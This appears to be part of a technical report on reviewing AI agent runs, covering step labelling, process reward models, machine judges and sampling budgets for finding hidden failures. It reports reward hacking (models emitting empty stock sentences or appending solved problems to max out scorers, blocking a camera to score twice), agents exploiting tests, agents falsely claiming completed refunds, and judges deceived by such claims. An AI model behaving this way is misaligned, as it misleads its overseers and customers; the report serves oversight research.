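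### What first-error labels leave out

Reviewers save time by stopping at the first wrong step, but they then learn nothing about the rest of the run. Suppose that 40% of refund runs contain a harmless early slip, such as a mistyped reservation number that the agent corrects, and that 10% of runs later issue the refund without a clear yes from the customer. If these faults are independent, reviewers who label only the first error will record the unauthorised refund in 6% of runs and miss it in the other 4%, because they stopped at the earlier slip. A developer who decided what to fix by counting these labels would work on the harmless slips before the unauthorised refunds.

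A scorer trained to find first errors has the same limitation. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to raise the scores of flawed mathematics solutions by inserting extra text. With one scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the researchers had to put the text before the first wrong step, because anything after that step would not have affected the score. If a developer trained a refund agent with a scorer like this, then once the agent had made a small slip, breaking a serious rule later in the run would not lower its score any further.

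A reviewer could instead mark the first error and then skim the remaining steps only for serious violations. This takes more work than stopping at the first error but less than labelling every step, and it lets the reviewer record where the run first went wrong separately from what its worst fault was.

### When step verdicts become the training target

Developers can also train an agent by rewarding it for steps that a process reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for a step's quality, so the agent can learn to write steps that score highly without being good, just as it can learn to pass a weak test.

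Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using step scores as the only reward. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never rose above 3% to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

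That sentence contains no error as a step, and under the PRM800K instructions a labeller would presumably have marked it neutral, because it is reasonable but makes no progress. If a developer counts neutral steps as positive, a solution made up entirely of such steps counts as error-free. That choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues used their scorer to pick among finished solutions, but it could matter a great deal if a model is trained to maximize the scores.

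To test what the Skywork scorer rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better mathematics. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had few chances to earn a reward by solving them correctly.

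Agrawal and colleagues compared step rewards with outcome rewards on easier problems. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the Qwen scorer, multiplying the step scores to get one reward per solution. The model solved 14.2% of MATH-500 after training on these rewards, compared with 39.8% after training on final-answer checks alone. A 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both methods, solving 61.0% with step scores and 61.7% with final-answer checks. Step scores therefore don't always ruin training, but here they gave the larger model no advantage over final-answer checks.

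Their own method uses the final-answer check whenever some of the model's attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt has failed, because the check then gives the model nothing to learn from. Trained this way, the small model solved 41.6% of MATH-500, only nine problems more than with final-answer checks alone. Another outcome-based method reached 44.4%. Still, the approach seems sensible for a developer with a reliable outcome check, because it limits the damage from a bad step scorer.

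How the step scores are combined affects which tricks raise a model's reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model whose reward was the sum of its step scores. It learned to write thinking steps without solving anything. With an unsuitable baseline for comparing solutions, it put everything into one enormous step. In another case, it replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing.

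Models can game whole-solution verdicts as well as step scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), language models read each solution and gave the verdict that served as its reward. When the judging models checked the steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a model that judged only the whole solution went smoothly until about training step 400, then collapsed too. The model in training had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one, already solved. A fixed rule that allows one final answer and nothing after it prevents this.

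These experiments all involve mathematics, but in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Choudhury based each action's score on how often recorded runs succeeded after taking it, so nobody had to label steps by hand. Over three rounds, each using a new scorer trained on fresh runs, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. But when Choudhury kept training against one scorer, the success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the action scores kept rising.

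Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the agent began to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose together. Agrawal and colleagues had more success with a scorer from another project, Math-Shepherd. The model trained directly on the Qwen scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen scorer but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. A second scorer may be a better safeguard if it doesn't share the first one's training data. In the household game, the outcome check revealed the problem because the game tracks whether the mug is in the cabinet.

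### Rewarding only plans that the reviewer understands

There is a case for supervising steps even if scorers can be fooled. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argues that an AI system optimized for outcomes will eventually be rewarded for gaming whatever measures them. If people approve each part of the work because they understand why it should help, the system isn't rewarded for a plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands. The essay compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers couldn't launch a hundred telescopes to see which ones worked, but they expected this one to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

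Ought also argues that step review is the only option for some tasks. Training a system on the results of its 30-year forecasts would mean waiting 30 years, but experts can judge now whether its reasoning is sound.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their method, MONA, rewards each step according to how useful the reviewer expects it to be, and ignores what happens later. In the programming experiment, the agent gets a score r₁ for its tests and r₂ for its code. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step with r₁ + r₂, so the agent can gain by writing simple tests that make a high r₂ easier to get. MONA rewards that step with r₁ alone, which removes the reason to make the tests easy. The agent trained with MONA did better on the separate, thorough tests.

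Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores. Ordinary training produced the hack even though every step had its own reward, so scoring the steps was not enough. MONA prevented the hack by not counting later rewards in favour of earlier steps. It also stopped the loan agent from using nationality.

A third experiment used a simple grid game where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with another box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of runs and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect source of approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

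Real reviewers aren't perfect, so Heath replaced the perfect approval with models trained to predict which actions belonged to the intended behaviour and which to the hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended, pushing a box into a hole, only 11.9% of the time. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned the task. Because it so rarely did the task as intended, the run is weak evidence on whether imperfect approval prevents hacking.

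MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The empty sentence that satisfied the Qwen scorer is another such hack, because it exploits an error in the scorer without a long plan. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making a bad step look good to the reviewer.

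The approval must not depend on what the step led to, either. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the task from the agent's summary. The agent learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the hack returned. Approval therefore can't rely on cheap step labels calculated from later success, such as Choudhury's, so a developer who wants this protection has to pay for people or models to judge the steps in advance.

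Step review also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its reviewers don't understand. AlphaGo would have had little chance of learning move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol this way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. Ought also had doubts about whether people would keep supervising process, since training a whole system on a measured result almost always improves that result. A company may find it hard to avoid such training if its competitors use it.

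### Which review catches which failure

No level of review can find future harm that nobody can foresee from the run. For example, an agent's code may pass every test and look sound to an expert, then fail a year later when another company changes its software.

In the table, "caught" means that an attentive reviewer with the policy and a complete record would normally find the failure. The outcome check has no extra rules that search the access log. First-error labelling is often marked "sometimes" because the reviewer stops at the first error and may not reach the failure.

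| Failure | Outcome check | Final-product review | First-error labelling | Labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, such as the $240 refund in run D | Caught: the database differs from the expected one | Caught: the account shows the amount | Sometimes: an earlier slip may end the reading | Caught: the refund call shows the amount |
| Incomplete work that the tests don't cover | Not caught: no test fails | Sometimes: the reviewer may try the missing case | Sometimes: an omission is easy to overlook | Sometimes: an omission has no step of its own |
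| Skipped identity check (run B) | Not caught: the database is correct | Not caught: the account looks normal | Sometimes: the reviewer needs a checklist | Sometimes: each step may look fine alone |
| False statement or invented fact (run C) | Not caught: the database is unaffected | Not caught: the reviewer doesn't read the messages | Sometimes: it may come after another error | Caught: it conflicts with the policy or the data |
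| Exploiting a test | Not caught: the exploit produces the pass | Sometimes: special-case code is visible, a copied answer isn't | Sometimes: the exploit may come after another error | Caught: the record shows the exploit |
| Damage later undone | Not caught: the final state is correct | Not caught: nothing remains to be seen | Sometimes: an earlier slip may hide it | Caught: the harmful action has its own label |
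| Success by luck or bad reasoning | Not caught: the answer is right | Not caught: the product is right | Sometimes: the agent may not write its reasoning down | Sometimes: the written reasoning may be misleading |
| Steps that are sound alone but harmful together | Sometimes: the harm may show in the final state | Sometimes: the product may look too simple | Not caught: there is no first wrong step | Sometimes: the reviewer has to connect the steps |
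| Serious violation after a small slip | Sometimes: it may change the final state | Sometimes: it may leave a visible trace | Not caught: the reviewer stops at the slip | Caught: the reviewer reads on |
| Unequal treatment of similar customers | Not caught: each result is correct | Not caught: each product is acceptable | Not caught: no step breaks a rule | Not caught: the pattern shows only across runs |
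| Unforeseeable harm after the run | Not caught: the check runs too early | Not caught: the product still works | Not caught: no step looks wrong yet | Not caught: the record ends before the harm |

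## Using models to make step review cheaper

A developer who can't afford to have people label every step can automate part of the work. A program can finish the run several times from each step and count the successes, or test each step against fixed rules. A language model can judge the steps, or draft labels for people to correct.

### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels the steps of mathematics solutions without human annotators. A language model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, then finishes the solution several times. A program compares the resulting answers with the stored correct answer. The step's soft label is the share of answers that match. Under the simpler hard label, a step counts as good if at least one answer matches.

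Suppose that a solution has four steps, the third contains an error, and the completer continues eight times from each.

| Solution up to | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 6 | 0.75 | Good |
| Step 2 | 5 | 0.63 | Good |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0 | Bad |
| Step 4 | 0 | 0 | Bad |

This takes 32 continuations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Athena* that K steps with T continuations each take T·K continuations in total. An outcome label, by contrast, takes one comparison with the stored answer.

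A developer who wants only the first error can find it with fewer continuations. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, starts in the middle of the solution. In the example, some continuations from step 2 succeed, so the first error must come later. None succeed from step 3, so the error is in that step, and the search has used 16 continuations instead of 32. The saving grows with the number of steps, because a solution with K steps and T continuations per step checked needs only about T·log₂K continuations. OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches them for errors. It produced 15 million labels with the same amount of computing that the exhaustive method used to produce 200,000.

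In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), the exhaustive method took about 23,040 A100 processor-hours to label nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, or 83 seconds per step, even with a completer of only 7 billion parameters. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is $46,000, or just under five cents a step. If PRM800K's labellers took five minutes per solution and earned $20 an hour, each of their ratings cost about 16 cents. On these assumptions, the exhaustive method costs a little under a third as much per step as human labelling. Shortcuts like OmegaPRM's lower the cost further.

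Human labellers judge whether a step is correct, but the automatic labels, as *SCAN* (2025) explains, estimate the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that step. A weak completer may fail even after a good step. If its chance of success is 10%, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a bad label. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes training on the count of successes, such as none out of eight, instead of treating the ratio as exact.

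A strong completer makes the opposite mistake. Wang and colleagues give the example of finding the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The solution includes a false step, 133 = 13 × 10. A weak completer builds on this step and gets a wrong answer. A strong one gets non-integer values, tries 19 × 7 instead, and reaches the correct sum of 205. The false step then gets a good label because the final answer is right. *Beyond the First Error* warns that this happens more with models that reflect on their work and correct it.

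Wang and colleagues suggest using both kinds of completer and keeping only the labels on which they agree. On 50 problems from PRM800K, the weak completer's labels matched the human ones 78.2% of the time and the strong completer's 83.4%. Where the two agreed, their labels matched 94.1% of the time. If all three figures cover the same steps, the completers agreed on only about 70% of them and gave the same wrong label on about 4%. The filter would then discard almost a third of the labels, probably including those for many of the hardest steps.

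Another remedy is to measure how much a step changes the chance of success. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone. A drop from 80% to 10% looks suspicious, even though the step would still get a hard label of "good". The paper sets the threshold for this ratio using expert-labelled steps, so the method still needs some human work.

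All of these refinements still depend on the outcome check. In run B of the refund example, the agent moves on to the cancellation without verifying the customer's identity. Continuations from that point will often end with a $480 refund to the right card, which matches the expected database, so the omission gets a good label. In run E, the customer asks for her refund on a gift card. Once the agent has paid it that way, continuations are very unlikely to produce the expected database, so a correct step gets a bad label. Running 800 continuations instead of eight would reduce the random variation in these labels but wouldn't correct them.

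For mathematics, the labels are still useful. A reward model trained on OmegaPRM's labels helped Gemini Pro solve 69.4% of MATH-500, compared with 67.6% for one trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for a majority vote. That test again counts correct final answers, which continuation labels are designed to predict. It is also harder to continue an agent's run from a midpoint than a math solution. The developer has to restore the database and the conversation before every attempt, and can't ask a real customer to repeat the rest of the conversation each time.

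### Rules for individual steps

A program can also check a step directly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes systems built from small operations, each with a contract that its output must satisfy. Some contracts concern types, such as a requirement that a tool call name an existing tool and supply arguments of the right kind. Others concern values, such as a requirement that any name the system extracts appear in the source text. Software can check both kinds exhaustively. A contract can also concern meaning, such as a requirement that a list of subtasks cover the whole request. Checks on meaning can catch some violations, but an output that passes may still be wrong.

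A program can satisfy the contracts and still do the task poorly. When Bhat replaced the method's guided search with random sampling but still required every program to satisfy the type rules, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

In the refund example, a type rule would accept run D because $240 is a valid amount, but a rule that compares the refund with what the customer paid would reject it. If the software applies the earlier identity-check rule during the run, it can block run B's refund before any money moves. Writing such rules may take a few hours, and applying them to each new run costs almost nothing.

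A rule checks only what its writer thought to specify. No simple rule catches run C's false statement about economy tickets. Rules can also be too rigid. One that requires a refund of the full booking price would reject a correct refund to a customer who cancels only one of her two tickets. Bhat limits the method to tasks whose intermediate outputs can be checked, and makes no claim about work such as summarising, where quality is a matter of judgement.

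### Machine judges

A machine judge is a language model that reviews the steps or the whole trajectory. It needs only a prompt and a few seconds per run, and it can at least try to assess things that nobody has written a rule for. The judge that Cao and colleagues used was usually right when it reported a violation, but we can't tell from that how many violations such judges miss.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed her refund when the database contains no refund. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, and 1,730 of those runs had failed the benchmark's check. A program sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. The agent claimed success in 616 failures and admitted that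 it couldn't finish or handed the case over in 753, and the rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

Five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, then reviewed about 300 of the runs. Advani tried five ways of prompting them, such as having them go through the run turn by turn or verify a list of criteria. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Giving it the full task specification instead produced 0.63.

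The judges seem to have treated an agent's claim of success as evidence that it had succeeded. The three judges that Advani tested for this effect rated runs in which the agent claimed success as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. Removing the agent's prose didn't solve the problem. When judges were given only the sequence of tool calls on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate personal apps, the best AUROC for telling false claims from admitted failures was 0.54, where chance is 0.5. Advani attributes this to the judges treating long, complicated sequences as a sign of success.

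A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words did much better on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because false successes seem to have been much more common in the judge's test. Half of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were right, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging one run in ten. But the judge also flagged about 8% of the real successes. If 7% of the runs in its test had been false successes, it would still have done far worse than the classifier, with only about one in nine of its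 flags right.

The classifier learns the vocabulary of one business, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Having 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class was enough to recover most of the loss.

These runs all fail the database comparison, so they are not hidden failures, and a developer with an expected database would catch them without a judge. The result matters for live customers' requests, which have no expected database. Newer judges may do better than the ones Advani used, which date from 2024 and 2025. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the environment, another check that a rule can do.

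In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer judge. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of runs by command-line programming agents and predict whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. The judge's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected at most 28.8% of such cases, and it reached that rate only when it knew the task's main requirements. When it knew only the task's name, it detected 18.2% of cases overall and just 3% of those caused by an ignored requirement, because it could hardly notice that the agent had ignored a requirement it hadn't been shown itself.

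### Agreement and accuracy

Developers often defend a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label 109,664 steps by agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They then labelled 50 trajectories themselves, or about 175 steps at the dataset's average of 3.5 per trajectory, and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. QwQ-32B had called 64% of all steps good, so a labeller who called every step good would have agreed with it that often.

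The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 label 500 steps under the same rules. It agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of final answers, 77% of searches and 56% of reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.12). QwQ-32B had the correct answer in its prompt, which makes final answers fairly easy to judge. Reasoning is harder to judge, and the labels for it were the least dependable. The sample had only 50 reasoning steps, but it suggests that an overall figure of 84% can hide large differences between kinds of step.

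Agreement between two models is even weaker evidence. The 91% agreement and kappa of 0.82 that Huang and colleagues report for Annotrace compare two models' answers to 22 questions about six runs, with no human verdicts included. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and two judges catch the same 40 but miss the other 60, perhaps because the agent sounds confident in all of them. If the judges also agree on the correct steps, their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, yet each has a sensitivity of 40%. Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but none of Advani's five judges did well, even though they came from four companies and included a Chinese laboratory's open model.

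### Drafts for people to correct

A developer can have people check the judge's work. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had three machine judges look for errors in every step of runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and on DA-Code, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then reviewed the flagged errors in 225 runs. They decided whether each flag was in the right place and whether the judge's explanation was sound.

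| Judge | Errors flagged | Right place, sound explanation | Right place, poor explanation | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 250 | 112 | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 157 | 109 | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 68 | 32 (13%) |

Reviewing the judge's flags took about 20 minutes per τ-bench trajectory and 30 per DA-Code trajectory, not much less than the 30 to 40 minutes of an unaided first reading in *TRAIL*, although the runs differ. A reviewer has to understand the conversation before deciding whether any of the roughly five flags per trajectory is right. More reasoning by the judge cut the share of false alarms from 41% to 16%, which saved some human work.

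Qwen3-235B has the best false-alarm result of the judges in the table, but it also missed many errors. It put 216 flags in the right place, while GPT-OSS-120B with high effort put 362 in the right place on the same runs. The runs therefore contained at least 362 errors, and Qwen3-235B found at most 60% of the total. Nobody knows how many errors all three judges missed, because Pisupati and colleagues saved labour by having annotators review only what the judges had flagged. The researchers acknowledge that the data can't be used to measure how many errors a judge misses.

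Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft labels, with supporting evidence, for 1,794 trajectories containing more than 63,000 steps. They asked more of their human reviewers. Two people read each trajectory in full, checked the evidence and decided every label. For failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Their agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label.

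Some of this agreement may come from the shared draft. Suppose the draft gets 20% of labels wrong, and each reviewer independently notices and corrects half of the mistakes. The two reviewers will agree on 90% of the labels, including 5% where both missed the same mistake. Discussing their disagreements won't reveal these cases. Still, if they settle every disagreement correctly, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 5%.

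The assumption of independence is optimistic. A draft can steer both reviewers towards the same parts of the run, so that they check what it mentions and skim the rest. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting value anchoring. The kappa from Zhao and colleagues can't show how strong anchoring was, because both reviewers worked from a draft. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions from PRM800K's labellers as a precaution against bias, but didn't measure the effect. The strength of anchoring can't be inferred from the small number of changes in the ATBench audit either, because the existing labels may have been right.

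A developer can test for anchoring by deleting some correct findings from the model's drafts and giving the same runs to two groups of reviewers, one with the altered drafts and one with no drafts. If the first group catches fewer of the errors that were deleted from the drafts, the drafts are making reviewers miss errors. It may also help to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's. Annotrace has the model answer first, but it records whether each answer came from a person or the model and never lets a suggestion overwrite a person's decision. This at least lets the developer see how often reviewers change the model's answers.

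### Measuring what a judge misses

To measure a judge's sensitivity, people have to read some runs that it did not flag, without seeing its verdicts. The precision of the estimate depends on how many real failures they find, not on how many runs they read. If the true sensitivity is around 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 60 failures, and estimating it to within five takes about 250. If one run in ten is a failure, people would have to read about 600 randomly chosen runs to find 60 failures, which would take 300 hours at 30 minutes per run.

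Reading the flagged runs and only a sample of the others takes less time but leaves more uncertainty. Suppose that a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 80 of the flags. They then read 100 of the 900 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find five failures. This suggests that the judge missed about 45 in all, which makes its sensitivity 80/125, or 64%. But five failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the sensitivity could be as low as 44% or as high as 84%. The reviewers have spent 100 hours and still can't say whether the judge misses one failure in six or more than half of them. (They will also miss some failures themselves, which calls for a further correction.)

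A single figure for all failures can also mislead. A judge might catch almost every skipped identity check but hardly any false statements about the rules, so each kind of failure that matters needs its own sample. If the judge catches all of 30 randomly chosen failures of one kind, the developer can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures of that kind. For rare kinds, the developer can plant failures, for example by inserting a false sentence about economy tickets into sound refund runs. Creating 30 test cases this way takes an afternoon, but an inserted sentence may be easier to spot than one the agent wrote.

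## Dividing a fixed number of reviewer hours

A developer can spend reviewer hours on suspicious runs to find more failures to fix, or on randomly chosen runs to estimate how common failures are. In the same number of hours, reviewers can check many runs quickly or a few slowly.

The examples below use assumed figures, which a developer should replace with its own. An agent has completed 10,000 runs, and 8,000 of them pass the outcome check. Step review takes 40 minutes per run and detects 90% of hidden failures. Final-product review takes five minutes and detects 30%. The 40 minutes for step review is about as long as the slower first readings took in the annotation projects described earlier.

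### A procedure to repeat during training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To follow the proxy–gold gap from one checkpoint to the next, they can do the following each time:

1. Run the outcome check on every run and record the pass rate.
2. Draw a random sample of the passes and a smaller random sample of the fails.
3. Mix the two samples and have reviewers judge the steps without knowing which runs passed.
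4. Have a second person read the runs on which the reviewer and the outcome check disagree.
5. Calculate the share of hidden failures among the passes and of false failures among the fails, and work out the gap from these.
6. Draw new runs at the next checkpoint and repeat.

With 100 passes, 30 fails and 20 second readings, this takes 100 hours.

Statisticians call this design double sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) defines it as sorting the whole sample with an imperfect classifier and part of it with a gold standard. *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations* credits the theory to Jerzy Neyman. Here the outcome check is the imperfect classifier, and step review stands in for the gold standard.

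*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes the same design for AI evaluation. It keeps the expert ratings in the calculation and uses them to correct the machine judge's ratings, whereas researchers commonly drop the expert ratings once the judge has agreed with them well enough. The result is valid even if the judge is poor, because the developer decides which runs people review and so knows each run's chance of selection.

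That only works if the selection is random. If reviewers choose the runs that look interesting, they learn little about the other 7,900 passes. Attempts at the same task also tend to fail in the same way, so reading every attempt at a few tasks gives less information than reading the same number of attempts spread over many tasks. It does help reviewers get to know the tasks well, as they did in the *CodeTracer* project. But if the verdicts on two attempts at a task have a correlation of 0.3, ten reviews on each of ten tasks give only about as much information as 27 independent reviews (100 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which analyses reviews of scientific papers, allows for such clustering by resampling whole papers when it calculates its margins of error. A developer can do the same with whole tasks.

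### How many failures a budget finds

Suppose the developer only wants to find hidden failures. With B hours, c hours per review, a share h of hidden failures among the passes and a sensitivity of s, reviewers can expect to find about

(B/c) · h · s

With 40 hours and h at 10%, final-product review covers 480 runs and finds about 14 failures (480 × 0.1 × 0.3). Step review covers 60 runs and finds about five (60 × 0.1 × 0.9). Final-product review takes an eighth of the time per run, so it finds more failures as long as its sensitivity is above an eighth of step review's sensitivity of 0.9, or about 11%.

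This comparison treats all hidden failures alike, but a review method with an average sensitivity of 0.3 may miss some kinds entirely. Suppose that 4% of passes have a fault that is visible in the product but not covered by any test, and 6% have a fault that is visible only in the trajectory, such as a skipped identity check. If final-product review detects 75% of the first kind and none of the second, its average sensitivity is still 0.3.

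| Use of 40 hours | Runs reviewed | Faults found that show in the product | Faults found that show only in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-product review | 480 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Step review | 60 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Extending the final-product review to all 8,000 passes would take 667 hours and still find no skipped identity checks.

The fourteenth example of a fault is also much less useful than the first. Once reviewers have found a few refunds issued without an identity check, a developer can write a rule that searches every log for the rest. So the chance of seeing each kind of fault at least once matters most. For a fault in 3% of passes, 60 step reviews with a sensitivity of 0.9 have an 81% chance of finding it at least once.

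A sensible plan is to start with some step reviews to learn what kinds of fault exist, then use the quickest review that can detect each kind. A program may be enough for the identity checks and a five-minute inspection for the incomplete products, which leaves the remaining step reviews for false statements to customers.

### Measuring the gap from 130 reviews

Estimating how common hidden failures are takes far fewer reviews than finding them all. Reviewing the steps of all 8,000 passes would take 5,333 hours, or about three years of full-time work, while reviewing 100 takes 67 hours. If ten of the 100 turn out to be hidden failures, the estimate of h is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5% to 17.4%. Multiplying h by the pass rate of 0.8 gives the amount hidden failures add to the pass rate, which is about 8 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 14.

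The precision depends on how many runs people review and hardly at all on the total number of runs. A random sample of 100 would give almost the same interval if the agent had 80,000 passes. But a very small sample gives a wide interval. With 20 hours, reviewers could read 30 passes, and if they found three hidden failures, the interval for h would run from 3.5% to 25.6%.

The 8-point estimate does not yet account for false failures. Suppose reviewers spend 20 hours reading 30 of the 2,000 fails and find that six deserved to pass. Then f is 20%, and false failures lower the pass rate by 0.2 × 20%, or 4 points. The estimated gap is therefore 8 − 4 = 4 points, and about 76% of runs deserve to pass.

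This estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so after 87 hours of reading, the developer can't be sure that the pass rate is too high overall. However, at least one pass in about 18 is probably a hidden failure. Halving the width of either interval would take four times as many reviews.

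### Reviewing suspicious runs more often

A suspicion score, whether from a machine judge or a simple classifier, can make the same number of reviews more useful. Suppose a program flags 10% of the passes, and half of the flagged runs are hidden failures, compared with 2% of the rest. Among 8,000 passes, the 800 flagged runs would include 400 hidden failures and the 7,200 unflagged runs would include 144, so h would be 6.8% overall.

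These proportions are demanding but not fanciful. They are close to what Advani's word-counting classifier achieved on false claims of success.

Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) discusses stratified sampling, in which a researcher divides a population into groups and samples each one separately. His rule for dividing the sample, now called Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation within it. When the groups are made up of agent runs, larger groups need more reviews because they count for more in the total, and more varied groups need more because one run's verdict is a poor guide to the next. If every run in a group deserved the same verdict, a single review would be enough.

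For pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard deviation is √(h(1 − h)), which is 0.5 in the flagged group and 0.14 in the unflagged group. Multiplying each by its group's share of the passes gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126. Out of 100 reviews, 28 should therefore go to flagged runs and 72 to unflagged ones. The table compares this split with others, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| How the 100 reviews are divided | Standard error of h | Expected hidden failures found |
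|---|---|---|
| At random from all passes | 2.5 points | 7 |
| 10 flagged, 90 unflagged | 2.1 points | 7 |
| 28 flagged, 72 unflagged | 1.8 points | 15 |
| 90 flagged, 10 unflagged | 4.0 points | 45 |
| 100 flagged | No estimate for the unflagged group | 50 |

A purely random sample would need about 205 reviews to reach a standard error of 1.8 points, so using the flags saves about 70 hours. The 28–72 split also finds twice as many failures. Shifting the split further towards the flagged group finds even more failures, but the estimate soon becomes worse than one from a random sample.

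Reviewers deliberately read too many flagged runs, so the developer can't just count the failures and divide by 100. If 14 of the 28 flagged runs and two of the 72 unflagged runs are hidden failures, that would give 16%. The correct calculation weights each group by its share of the passes:

h ≈ 0.1 × 14/28 + 0.9 × 2/72 = 7.5%

Equivalently, each flagged run in the sample stands for about 29 runs (800/28) and each unflagged run for 100 (7,200/72). *TS-Neyman* (2026) cites this kind of weighting, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, as the standard method when some units are more likely to be selected than others. A run keeps the weight of the group it came from, whatever the reviewer finds. If an unflagged run is a blatant failure, it still stands for 100 unflagged runs, and moving it to the flagged group would hide what the flags missed.

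The unflagged group needs reviews even though most of them find nothing. In this example it contains 26% of all hidden failures, and the developer knows that only because people sampled it. If the program had a blind spot and the true rate of hidden failures among unflagged runs were 10% instead of 2%, that group would contain 720 of them, and reading every flagged run would not reveal any.

### Smaller gains in practice

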